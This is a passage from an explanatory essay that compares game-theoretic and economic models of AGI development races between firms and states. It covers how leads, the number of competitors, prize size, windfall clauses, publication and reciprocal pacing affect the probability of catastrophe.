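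Aschenbrenner also thought, in 2024, that China had not yet recognised the importance of AGI, but he expected it to do so anyway once AI began to automate software engineering and earn enormous revenues. On his view American restraint would waste time, while the critics think it could prevent the race. China's restraint so far is consistent with both views. Its behaviour during a visible American slowdown would be much better evidence of which is right.

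Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Each side may misjudge who is ahead, and two countries could go to war because both expect to win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader knows exactly how much safety it can maintain and still win, but a real leader that underestimated its lead would skip more precautions than necessary.

### Laggards that gamble

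In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead never increases the danger, because the team with the highest score always wins and the leader can give up just enough safety to stay ahead of the second team. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about states competing over military technologies such as AI, assumes that the state that is behind can still win by luck, and finds that a lead can then be more dangerous than a tie.

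In the model, each of two states has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level in any period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, deployment is safe and always works. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both states lose 1 if there is a disaster, such as an accidental war.

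A simple example that ignores the leader's response shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose that deploying now has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing. A laggard that is certain to lose if it waits will deploy if

0.3e > 0.1(1 − e),

or when hostility exceeds 0.25. If it has caught up, and has an even chance of winning safely by waiting, it deploys only when hostility exceeds 0.5. If it is so far behind that its chance of winning by deploying now is 5 per cent, the threshold is 0.67. At a hostility of 0.4, the capable laggard is therefore the only one of the three that gambles.

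Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace. Runners who are level have a good chance of winning without cheating and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If hostility is moderate, the laggard waits instead, and the danger rises when it catches up, because both states begin to deploy the weaker version.

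This means that Aschenbrenner's plan could be most dangerous while the United States is still building its lead. A two-year lead might persuade China to give up, but a smaller one could leave China desperate and still close enough to gamble. Aschenbrenner expects last-ditch attempts at sabotage and hopes to prevent them by offering the deal. Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the laggard sometimes races alone, points to the same danger. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should help the laggard catch up or the leader pull away, since lowering hostility may work better than either and, in their model, never raises the risk of disaster.

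Safety research has a less certain effect, because states may respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. In one of their examples, hostility is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version of the technology carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version carries a 22 per cent risk, neither state uses it, and they deploy the weaker version only if the laggard catches up. Their formulas then give a probability of disaster of about 4 per cent. If researchers lower the risk of the most powerful version to 16 per cent, both states deploy it immediately, and the probability of disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Further improvements would lower it again, since the states cannot act any more boldly than they already do.

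These figures describe the safest equilibrium, so real states might do worse. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who would deploy the dangerous version anyway and so benefit from any improvement. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they have a large one, or focus on making a weaker technology safer so that states choose it instead. This advice would be hard to follow because a researcher would have to know how close each state was to deploying.

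### Whether victory brings control

A country could also win the race and still be unable to disarm its rivals. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and destroy its nuclear forces before they could respond. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such an attack even if a superintelligence carried it out. If Fearon is right, the loser would keep its deterrent and the winner would gain much less than Aschenbrenner thinks. Countries would then have less reason to fear coming second, which would make the race safer.

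The harder problem is that the winner may be unable to control its AI. With a lead of 0.2 and a hostility of 0.8, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model always wins, but three-quarters of its victories end in disaster. The model also ends when somebody builds the first AI, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the danger to continue, because later and stronger systems may escape control even if the first does not. If a winner had to build three generations of AI, each with a 90 per cent chance of being safe, all three would be safe only 73 per cent of the time. A leader that had used up its whole lead on the first generation would be level with its rival when it started on the second.

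They also point out that some of the necessary precautions are political. Countries need time to pass laws, to keep AI away from people who would misuse it, and to reach an agreement that gives the loser no reason to go to war. Faster AI research does little to speed up these political steps, so a lead long enough for the technical work could still be too short.

### Making defeat less frightening

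Armstrong and colleagues prefer to work on hostility. They suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, calculate what one such measure would achieve. Every company promises to give a share t of its winnings to good causes if it wins. If d measures how much worse a company finds those donations than a victory of its own, on the same scale as hostility, the promise multiplies hostility by

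(1 − t) / (1 − td).

If the companies pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, hostility falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.45. The leader's payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41 even though it gives away half the prize, because it is much more likely to survive and keep the rest. The second company's payoff rises from 0.05 to about 0.23. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from such a promise when the race is most dangerous. The researchers would make the promise binding only if every competitor signed, so that no company gave up part of the prize alone.

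A leader can also share knowledge before the race is over. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer. When technological leadership is very valuable, however, it can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is within a certain range.

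Aschenbrenner's deal would also reduce what China has to fear, but he would offer it only once an American victory was certain. By then China would have had strong reason to cut corners, and the United States would already have decided how careful to be. An earlier offer would help more if China believed it, but China would have serious grounds for doubt, because a winner as powerful as Aschenbrenner describes could break its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for companies, since a winner might become strong enough to disrupt the courts meant to enforce its pledge.

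## The number of competitors and the size of the prize

A race between the United States and China has two players, but the number of companies in a race can change as they enter, merge or give up, and governments can influence that number. Several economists have therefore asked whether fewer competitors would make AGI safer, and how much of the danger comes from the prize they compete for.

### Why few teams enter

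Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2020, treat the race as an all-pay contest. Every team pays for its research, but only the winner gets the prize, and possibly nobody wins. If a team spends x and its rival spends y, the team's chance of building AGI is

a × x / (b + x + y),

where a is the best chance its technology allows and b measures how hard the research is. The prize is worth 1 and each unit of spending costs c. A team wants the highest chance of winning that it can get without expecting to lose money, so it is willing to spend until the two teams' total reaches a/c − b.

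Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.05 for both teams, while a is 0.4 for the stronger team and 0.3 for the weaker one. The stronger team is willing to spend until total spending reaches 7, and the weaker one only until it reaches 5. The stronger team therefore spends 7, the weaker one stays out because it would lose money on every unit, and AGI has a 35 per cent chance of arriving. With any number of teams, only those with the highest limit enter. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that there will probably never be very many serious competitors.

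This depends on what the teams want. If the stronger team maximises its profit instead of its chance of winning, it spends only 1.5. The weaker team then enters and spends 3.5, and the probability that either team builds AGI falls to 27.5 per cent.

Naudé and Dimitri also add a second prize for an advanced AI that falls short of AGI. If such a system is worth 0.25 and the stronger team's best chance of ending up with it is 0.4, that team's spending rises from 7 to 9 and its chance of building AGI from 35 to 36 per cent. They recommend that governments create such a prize by buying advanced AI only if it meets safety requirements, which would also make competing more expensive. They also propose taxing the winner, at a higher rate the less friendly its AGI is. A tax of 50 per cent would cut the stronger team's spending to 3, and above 87.5 per cent no team would enter. Finally, they want to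 reform patent law, because patents on an AGI's own inventions could make the prize much larger.

A second prize makes AGI more likely, while the tax makes it less likely. Teams in the model cannot choose how careful to be, so a second prize can improve safety only through the conditions a government attaches to it. The tax requires a government that can judge how friendly an AGI is and can still collect money from its owner.

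### The same resources spread over more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction of its own on speed, so the industry moves faster and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

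They also find that each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, every firm expects to lose but races anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

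A simplified example, not taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. Winning is worth 10 to a firm, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm. A firm's chance of finishing at any moment is proportional to what it spends on speed. The risk of catastrophe is proportional to the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed, and is 50 per cent if it spent everything. Firms discount the future by 5 per cent a year, and AGI would take a little over three years on average if the whole industry spent everything on speed.

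| Firms sharing the resources | Share spent on speed | Risk of catastrophe | What AGI is worth to each firm on arrival | Risk if every firm has four times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 13.7% | 7.3 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 44% | 21.9% | 1.7 | 20.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 53% | 26.6% | −0.8 | 27.0% |
| 6 | 56% | 28.1% | −1.6 | 29.0% |

The critical number here is three. With four firms, AGI is worth −0.8 to each, but a firm that drops out while the other three continue gets −2.7 when one of them finishes.

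The last column shows why extra resources can make AGI either safer or more dangerous. A firm that spends a little more on speed is more likely to win the race now, but it gives up whatever it could expect if the race continued. With two firms, each has an expected benefit from AGI if the race continues. Extra resources bring that benefit closer, so each firm can be more careful. With six firms, each has an expected loss instead, and extra resources bring it closer, which makes each firm more eager to win before a rival finishes.

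Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal at their critical number, although extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner. A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded industry safer and a concentrated one more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so they can pursue both safety and capability.

The model gives some support to two other measures. If one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its rivals should slow down too, because a more careful rival is less of a threat and there is less reason to hurry. All of them can end up better off. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private firms. But it would also be another competitor, so the benefit depends on whether it stays cautious when it falls behind.

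Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation out of self-interest, because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. This explains how a chief executive can call for rules while investing billions in AI. It does not rule out the critics' suspicion that the leading companies want rules to keep others out, because firms in the model could gain from having fewer rivals as well as slower ones.

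### When two competitors are the worst case

Polborn, one of the three economists, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that a single developer is safest, a race between two is the most dangerous, and each additional competitor makes the race safer.

In that model, each player decides how much to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the least restricted technology. A player that is more cautious than its most reckless rival therefore weakens its own technology without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all the players choose the same restrictions.

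The danger then depends on whether a player would gain by loosening its restrictions slightly more than everyone else. Doing so adds the same risk of catastrophe however many rivals there are. But a slight advantage is less likely to decide a contest among ten players than one between two, so each player has less to gain from loosening when there are more players.

In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion as restrictions loosen. With N players, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

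1 / (1 + N²(1 + w/N) / ((N − 1)αw)),

where w is the value of winning divided by the cost of catastrophe, and α measures how far a stronger technology decides the contest. The table uses Polborn's values of 0.1 for w and 3 or 30 for α, and adds a case with a much larger prize.

| Players | w = 0.1, α = 3 | w = 0.1, α = 30 | w = 3, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% | 25.0% |
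| 5 | 4.5% | 32% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% | 17.2% |

When strength is nearly decisive, two players accept a 42 per cent risk for a prize only a tenth as large as their loss from a catastrophe. The last column shows that two players are not always the worst case when the prize is larger than that loss. Polborn's proof that they are the worst case covers only prizes up to the size of the loss. The outcome can also be worse than the table suggests, because a player gains nothing by keeping its own restrictions if everyone else has dropped all of theirs.

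The two papers differ mainly in where the danger comes from. In the later one, the risk depends on how the winner divided its resources, and an extra firm leaves each with less to divide. In the earlier one, every player has a working technology, the most reckless player determines the risk for all, and a new player doesn't reduce the others' resources. The earlier model fits a world in which several companies deploy similar systems and any one of them could cause a disaster. The later model fits better if the first AGI determines the outcome and chips are scarce.

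Polborn's model also implies that a merger's effect on risk depends on which firms merge. The player that values victory most determines how reckless all the others are. A merger that made this player cautious could lower the risk. A merger of two cautious players would leave the reckless player with fewer rivals and would usually raise the risk.

### Three laboratories and a common rule

Gan quantifies the effect of competition by adding rival laboratories to the single-developer model described earlier. In that model, the benefit of slowing down is the cumulative hazard removed by a month's delay. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, and if they avoid one, a single laboratory wins a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a laboratory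 one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three were level.

Suppose three laboratories follow a common rule that sets one research share for all. Like the single developer, they should accept another month of delay if it removes at least 0.25 per cent of cumulative hazard, because one of them will win the prize in any case. A laboratory deciding alone has two further reasons to refuse. Its own delay removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove, and it loses ground in the contest for the prize. With N laboratories, the threshold for accepting a month of delay becomes

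N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the discount rate, κ is the strength of the contest (7.5 per cent a month) and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake (one half). For three laboratories this gives 8.3 per cent, which consists of 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard that each laboratory ignores and 7.5 for the contest.

| Who decides | Threshold per month | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
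|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three laboratories, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three laboratories that each count all the hazard from their own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Two racing laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing laboratories | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% |
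| Five racing laboratories | 12.5% | 95% | 15 | 81% |

With four laboratories, research already takes all the compute except the fixed 5 per cent for safety, so a fifth laboratory cannot speed up the race. A common rule would still help if the industry refused to wait 69 months. The best rule that delays AGI by no more than a year leads to a 47 per cent probability of catastrophe.

Gan assumes that three racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The 7.5 per cent attributed to the contest is therefore what remains after accounting for impatience and ignored hazard. The calculation does show that those two causes alone would be far too weak to produce such a fast race.

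The share of the danger due to the contest depends on which cause one removes first. If speed no longer helps a laboratory win the prize, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction a common rule achieves. If the laboratories first take full account of the hazard they create, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The causes reinforce each other, because a laboratory that counts a third of the hazard behaves as if every private gain from speed were three times as large.

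If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the difference when it is counted first and 20 per cent when it is counted second, an average of 44 per cent. Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous should therefore put more weight on weakening the contest, and less on making laboratories accountable for the hazard they create, than someone who thinks it is fairly safe.

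In the runs with two to five laboratories, Gan assumes that the danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds its own hazard, competitive pressure peaks at three laboratories and weakens beyond that, much as in Polborn's model, so each laboratory may slow down when another joins. The total risk still rises with every addition up to five, because more projects could go wrong.

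### One laboratory's restraint

A single careful laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 per cent of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement from a rule that binds all three. Most of that fall comes from nearly eliminating one of the three sources of hazard, which would have lowered the probability to about 61 per cent even if the other two laboratories had not cut their research.

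When one laboratory falls back, its rivals may even speed up. Each rival is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, but a further head start also adds more to its chances than before. For small changes, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times what a laboratory keeps without it, where N is the number of laboratories. The prize must therefore be worth more than three times that amount with three laboratories, and more than eight times with four.

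Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitment by one firm, but they assume that the others believe it. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all three laboratories to follow the common rule would not hold. Once they had slowed to the recommended speed, another month of delay would remove only 0.25 per cent of cumulative hazard, but each laboratory would give up a month only if that removed at least 8.3 per cent. The White House accord of September 2026 does not limit speed, so it leaves the incentive to go faster in place.

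### Publishing every discovery

Secrecy gives laboratories part of their reason to race. Gan shows that if every laboratory immediately published its capability findings, they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set, even if no one imposed one. None could get ahead, because each discovery would reach the others right away. Each would also take full account of the danger, because more research by one laboratory would bring AGI closer for all three and add to the hazard in the same proportion. Each laboratory would therefore weigh the two exactly as the industry as a whole would.

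Immediate publication would remove the lead itself, which is different from letting competitors see how far ahead each of them is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous, because the teams learn how much safety they have to give up to win.

Gan gives three reasons why publication would achieve less in practice. If laboratories published after a delay, a discovery would still give its owner a head start, and a three-month delay could raise a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 25 per cent. Laboratories could also keep their most valuable research private, which would restore their reason to hurry. Finally, published findings would reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. An American government that used publication to slow its own laboratories would also help Chinese laboratories catch up, unless it could limit publication to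 domestic companies.

The catastrophe in Gan's model is also a loss of control, not deliberate misuse. Publishing the methods behind a dangerous AI system would help criminals and terrorists as well as competitors, so the model's ideal policy could be a poor one where misuse is the main danger.

### Fewer companies and more market power

In Gan's model, merging two of three laboratories would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. A monopolist with the same stakes would choose the speed that a common rule would set, and the probability would be 6 per cent. Taken alone, these figures strongly support consolidation.

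The model leaves out the drawbacks of consolidation. It has no prices and no customers who can go elsewhere. A monopolist could charge more, offer worse products and have great influence over the government that is supposed to supervise it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that there is already meaningful concentration both among the companies that supply computing infrastructure and among those that build AI models. It warned that companies may increase this concentration by buying up other stages of production and through circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their own customers.

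Mergers could also enlarge the prize by leaving customers with fewer alternatives, which would give the remaining laboratories more reason to hurry. If the merger from three laboratories to two doubled the prize, the threshold for accepting a month of delay would fall from 8.3 to 6.1 per cent rather than to 5.0, so about a third of the benefit would be lost.

A common rule on research would provide the same safety as a monopoly without requiring a merger, so it is the better policy if somebody can enforce it. The companies would still compete for customers and would have more compute to serve them. Gan therefore argues that competition authorities should distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. But the model does not include prices or demand, so it cannot be used to show that customers would gain, and Gan does not claim that an exemption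 from competition law would be harmless.

### How much the winner gains

The other way to make the race less dangerous is to shrink the prize. If the prize made up a quarter of what Gan's three laboratories have at stake instead of half, they would use 8 per cent of their compute for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. If it made up three quarters, the probability would rise to 81 per cent. Halving the strength of the contest, meaning how much being early helps a laboratory win, has nearly the same effect as halving the prize's share, because only the product of the two matters.

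Analysts disagree about how much an early lead is worth. An essay in Lawfare argues that rivals quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer AI, so a company that races ahead often speeds up its competitors. It adds that few AI products become more valuable as more people use them, unlike telephones or social networks, so being first gives little lasting protection. A RAND report describes how a lead could last. Better AI attracts more use, which brings in money for more chips and further improvements, and the gap could grow until followers can no longer catch up. Both accounts could be right, because competitors may copy a model within months but still lack the data centres to run it at scale. In that case, much of the prize would go to whoever owned the most hardware, and a short lead in research would matter less than the race models assume.

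Governments and companies can also shrink the prize deliberately. A measure slows the race only if it narrows the gap between winning and losing. The best-known proposal for shrinking the prize is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2020 to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. A second prize of the kind Naudé and Dimitri propose would not shrink the prize, since it adds money to the race.

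Bova and colleagues find that the promise becomes more attractive to companies as the number of competitors grows. Suppose the companies sign before they know who is ahead, and promise to give away everything they win. Each gains if

d < 1 − its expected payoff without the promise,

where d again measures how much worse the donations are for a company than keeping the prize. In their main example, hostility between the companies is 0.5.

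| Competitors | Risk of disaster without a windfall clause | A company gains by signing if d is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.81 |

With five or more competitors, a company may sign the promise even if it would rather see a rival win than see the money go to the chosen causes. Without the promise, it would probably lose the race or be destroyed in the disaster, so it gives up very little by signing.

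A company that already knows it is ahead can do well with a smaller promise. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2 and a hostility of 0.8, the leader had a safety of only 0.25. If d is 0.2, a promise to give away 79 per cent of the prize would make full safety possible and raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.84. Bova and colleagues infer that companies would seldom want to abandon the clause after learning who was ahead, though the leader might want to renegotiate a promise that was larger than necessary.

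These large benefits come from a model in which the leader turns every reduction in hostility into more safety. In Gan's model, partial promises help less. If three laboratories promised to give away half the prize and placed no value on the donations, the threshold for accepting a month of delay would fall from 8.3 to 5.8 per cent, still far above the 0.25 per cent under a common rule. If they gave away the whole prize, there would be no contest and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent. In Tan's model, too, sharing works well only when the loser gets nearly half.

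A windfall clause also covers only profits. The first company to build AGI might gain political influence and control over how others use the technology, which are harder to share. A laboratory that races because it distrusts its rivals with that power would still have a reason to hurry even if every competitor had signed the clause.

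## Racing and pacing when rivals can respond over time

A windfall clause tries to calm the race with a promise about how it will end, but rivals can also influence each other while the race is still going on. If a laboratory slows down, its competitor may slow down too, while speeding up may end the competitor's restraint. Most of the models so far leave this out because their players choose only once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of moves would be more realistic than their single choice. In Gan's model, laboratories fix their research share for the whole period, so they cannot respond to a rival that breaks a pledge.

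A rival's ability to respond matters most in the prisoner's dilemma. In the opening example, a developer got 8 by racing against a rival that held back, and 6 if both held back. But it gets the 8 only until the rival reacts. If the rival notices at once and races too, the choice is between 6 for both and 2 for both, so the developer no longer gains by racing. Young's repeated game went part of the way toward modeling such responses.

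### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models a race in which two firms can react to each other over time. Each firm sets its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

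The more capable firm sets the frontier. As long as the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, both firms face a hazard that never falls, and may rise, as the distance grows. The hazard continues during a pause until safety has caught up, because the systems that firms have already built remain dangerous. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm earns

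profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

Racing raises a firm's own profit at rate α, and a racing rival lowers it at rate β. α is larger than β, so profits grow at rate α − β when both firms race. When both pace along the threshold, profits grow at rate g(α − β) and there is no risk. Firms discount future profits at rate r and pay nothing for development itself.

In the main example, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and r is 3. If one unit of time stands for ten years, racing adds 20 per cent a year to a firm's own profits and takes 10 per cent a year off its rival's. Firms that pace advance at half speed, and the discount rate is a steep 30 per cent a year.

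### Effective hazard and the two cutoffs

The danger can grow the longer the firms race, so Fudenberg and Koh condense it into one number. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make permanent racing, from a level start on the safety threshold, worth exactly as much to a firm as it is under the true hazard. If R is the value of permanent racing, in multiples of the firm's current profit, then

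effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β).

This follows because a profit that grows at α − β, discounted at r and exposed to a constant hazard λ, is worth 1/(r − α + β + λ). In the main example R is 0.3448, so 1/R is 2.9 and the effective hazard is 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, or 9 per cent a year on the ten-year scale. This effective hazard is an average of the hazards the firms would face over time, with more weight on early ones because firms discount later profits and may not survive to earn them.

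The paper's main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Range if g = 0.5 | Range if g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both always race; lasting joint pacing is impossible | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Between the cutoffs | Both always race, or both pace | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Both pace; always racing is no longer an equilibrium | Above 1.0 | Above 0.2 |

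Both cutoffs depend on how the growth lost by pacing compares with the danger avoided. When two firms pace together instead of racing together, their profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)(α − β), but they avoid the effective hazard. Pacing together is better if that hazard is larger than the lost growth. A firm that paces while its rival races loses more growth, (1 − g)α, because only its own progress slows. The hazard must therefore be higher for a firm to slow down alone.

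Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing, which makes the game a deadlock. Between the cutoffs, it resembles a stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma does not arise because each firm can see the other's speed and match it before a lead develops.

These equilibria depend only on the current state of the race. Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on everything the firms have done. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start tied at the threshold race forever even under these strategies.

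### Why slowing down alone fails

Suppose the leader is exactly at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind, which is a year of racing on the ten-year scale. If the leader slows to the speed of safety while the rival races, the rival catches up after two years. The table below gives the leader's payoff in multiples of its current profit. The middle row is the paper's own case, and the other rows follow from the same formulas.

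| Effective hazard | Leader races from the start | Leader paces until caught, then both race | Leader paces until caught, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4348 | 0.3890 | 0.3699 |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 1.2 | 0.3125 | 0.3219 | 0.3699 |

At a hazard of 0.9, the leader benefits from slowing down if the rival also slows down once it has caught up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gains two safe years but loses its lead, and its payoff is 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would get by racing. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off pacing. At a hazard of 1.2, two years of safety are worth more than the lead, so the leader slows down even against a rival that always races.

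In the middle row, a failed slowdown loses the leader only 1.5 per cent, while a successful one gains it 7 per cent. A leader should therefore try slowing down if it thinks the chance of the rival joining in is more than about 17 per cent. The loss is this small because the leader can start racing again as soon as it sees that the rival will not pace. Slowing down would be less attractive if the lost lead were hard to recover for other reasons, such as customers having moved permanently to the rival.

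When two firms are exactly level, each has less to gain from slowing down alone, because the other then sets the frontier and the danger stays the same. The firm that pauses still has some protection, because the firm that moves ahead now controls the risk, and if it is cautious for the sake of its own survival, it protects both. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to derive a minimum payoff for each firm and a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date. The ceiling applies if r is greater than α and safety advances at more than half of full speed.

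### The threat that sustains a truce

Firms can sustain a truce by threatening to race forever if either breaks it. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races once either departs from the agreed path. In the main example, two level firms on the threshold each get 0.4 from pacing. A firm that breaks the truce gets at most 0.3448 from then on, because its rival responds at once. The threat therefore works whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing.

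A threat doesn't deter a rival if carrying it out would hurt the firm that made it. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold and both firms have begun to race. A firm that slows until it is one unit of capability behind where racing would have put it divides its profit by e². In return, it avoids at most 1/(1 − g) = 2 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, which multiplies its chance of survival by no more than e^1.8. Because e^1.8 is less than e², the firm does better to keep racing, so the threat is credible.

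In general, the threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 here. With a hazard of 1.2, easing off could multiply the chance of survival by as much as e^2.4, so a firm might not carry out its punishment. But at that hazard, the firms can sustain pacing without the threat.

If firms punish a lapse by racing forever, triggering the punishment by mistake makes disaster eventually certain, because the hazard never returns to zero. The pacing equilibrium in the main theorem is more forgiving. If one firm pulls ahead, the other races until it catches up, the leader waits if safety is close enough, and then both pace again. This rule sustains pacing from the same lower cutoff as the threat of racing forever, and lets firms recover from a single lapse. In the model, then, an agreement does not need the harshest punishment available. Stafford and Trager's pact goes further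 by replacing punishment with a reward.

Firms can also use threats to protect a dangerous arrangement. If α exceeds the sum of the discount rate and the hazard, two firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns racing above the threshold than by pacing. Each waits for its turn because racing out of turn would start a permanent race. Firms that cooperate may therefore still be taking risks the public would reject.

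### Whether people reciprocate

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence on how people respond to a rival. The researchers paired volunteers in a repeated race and analysed the choices of 338 of them. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each additional round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

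Players tended to copy their opponents. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were nearly twice as high after their opponent had chosen it. Players were also more likely to switch to the safe option if their opponent had previously played safe. Players who had fallen behind took more risks, while those who were ahead usually took fewer.

These results support the assumption that one player's restraint can lead the other to show restraint too. The behaviour of the players who were behind also resembles Fudenberg and Koh's forgiving rule, under which the follower races until it catches up with the leader. In their model, the follower's racing is harmless if the leader stays on the threshold, because a follower below the threshold adds no risk.

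The evidence on how danger itself affects players' behaviour is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether players behaved more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent instead of 60, and found no difference. They looked for the effects of opponents' choices only after that test. The setback also affected only one player, so the experiment could not show how people respond to a disaster that would ruin both.

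### When safety is too far behind

Whether firms will agree to a truce depends on when it begins. If the frontier is already above the threshold, they must first pause until safety catches up. During the pause, their profits stop growing but the hazard continues. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level prefer to pause only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or 15 months on the ten-year scale. If the wait is longer, both prefer to race, even though they could have kept a truce that began earlier.

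A firm with a lead is less willing to pause, because its rival will use the pause to close the gap. If the rival is a year behind, the leader pauses only if safety will catch up within about six months. If the rival is more than about three years behind, the leader keeps racing even from the threshold, where pacing would be perfectly safe. When the hazard rises with distance, a leader may also race a little further before pausing, to earn more during the wait.

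Fudenberg and Koh's model poses a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to build a large lead and use it for safety. In the model, the leader earns money for as long as its lead lasts, so a larger lead gives it more to lose by waiting. But when the hazard is very high, above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces however far ahead it is.

### Patience and faster safety research

Fudenberg and Koh prove that patience, a greater hazard and faster progress in safety all favour pacing. In their main example, the hazard rises by 6.4 for each unit of distance above the threshold. If the discount rate falls from 3 to 1.5, firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race, and the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to about 1.26. The cutoffs stay at 0.5 and 1.0, so the effective hazard now exceeds the upper one and always racing is no longer an equilibrium, even though the technology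 is as dangerous as before.

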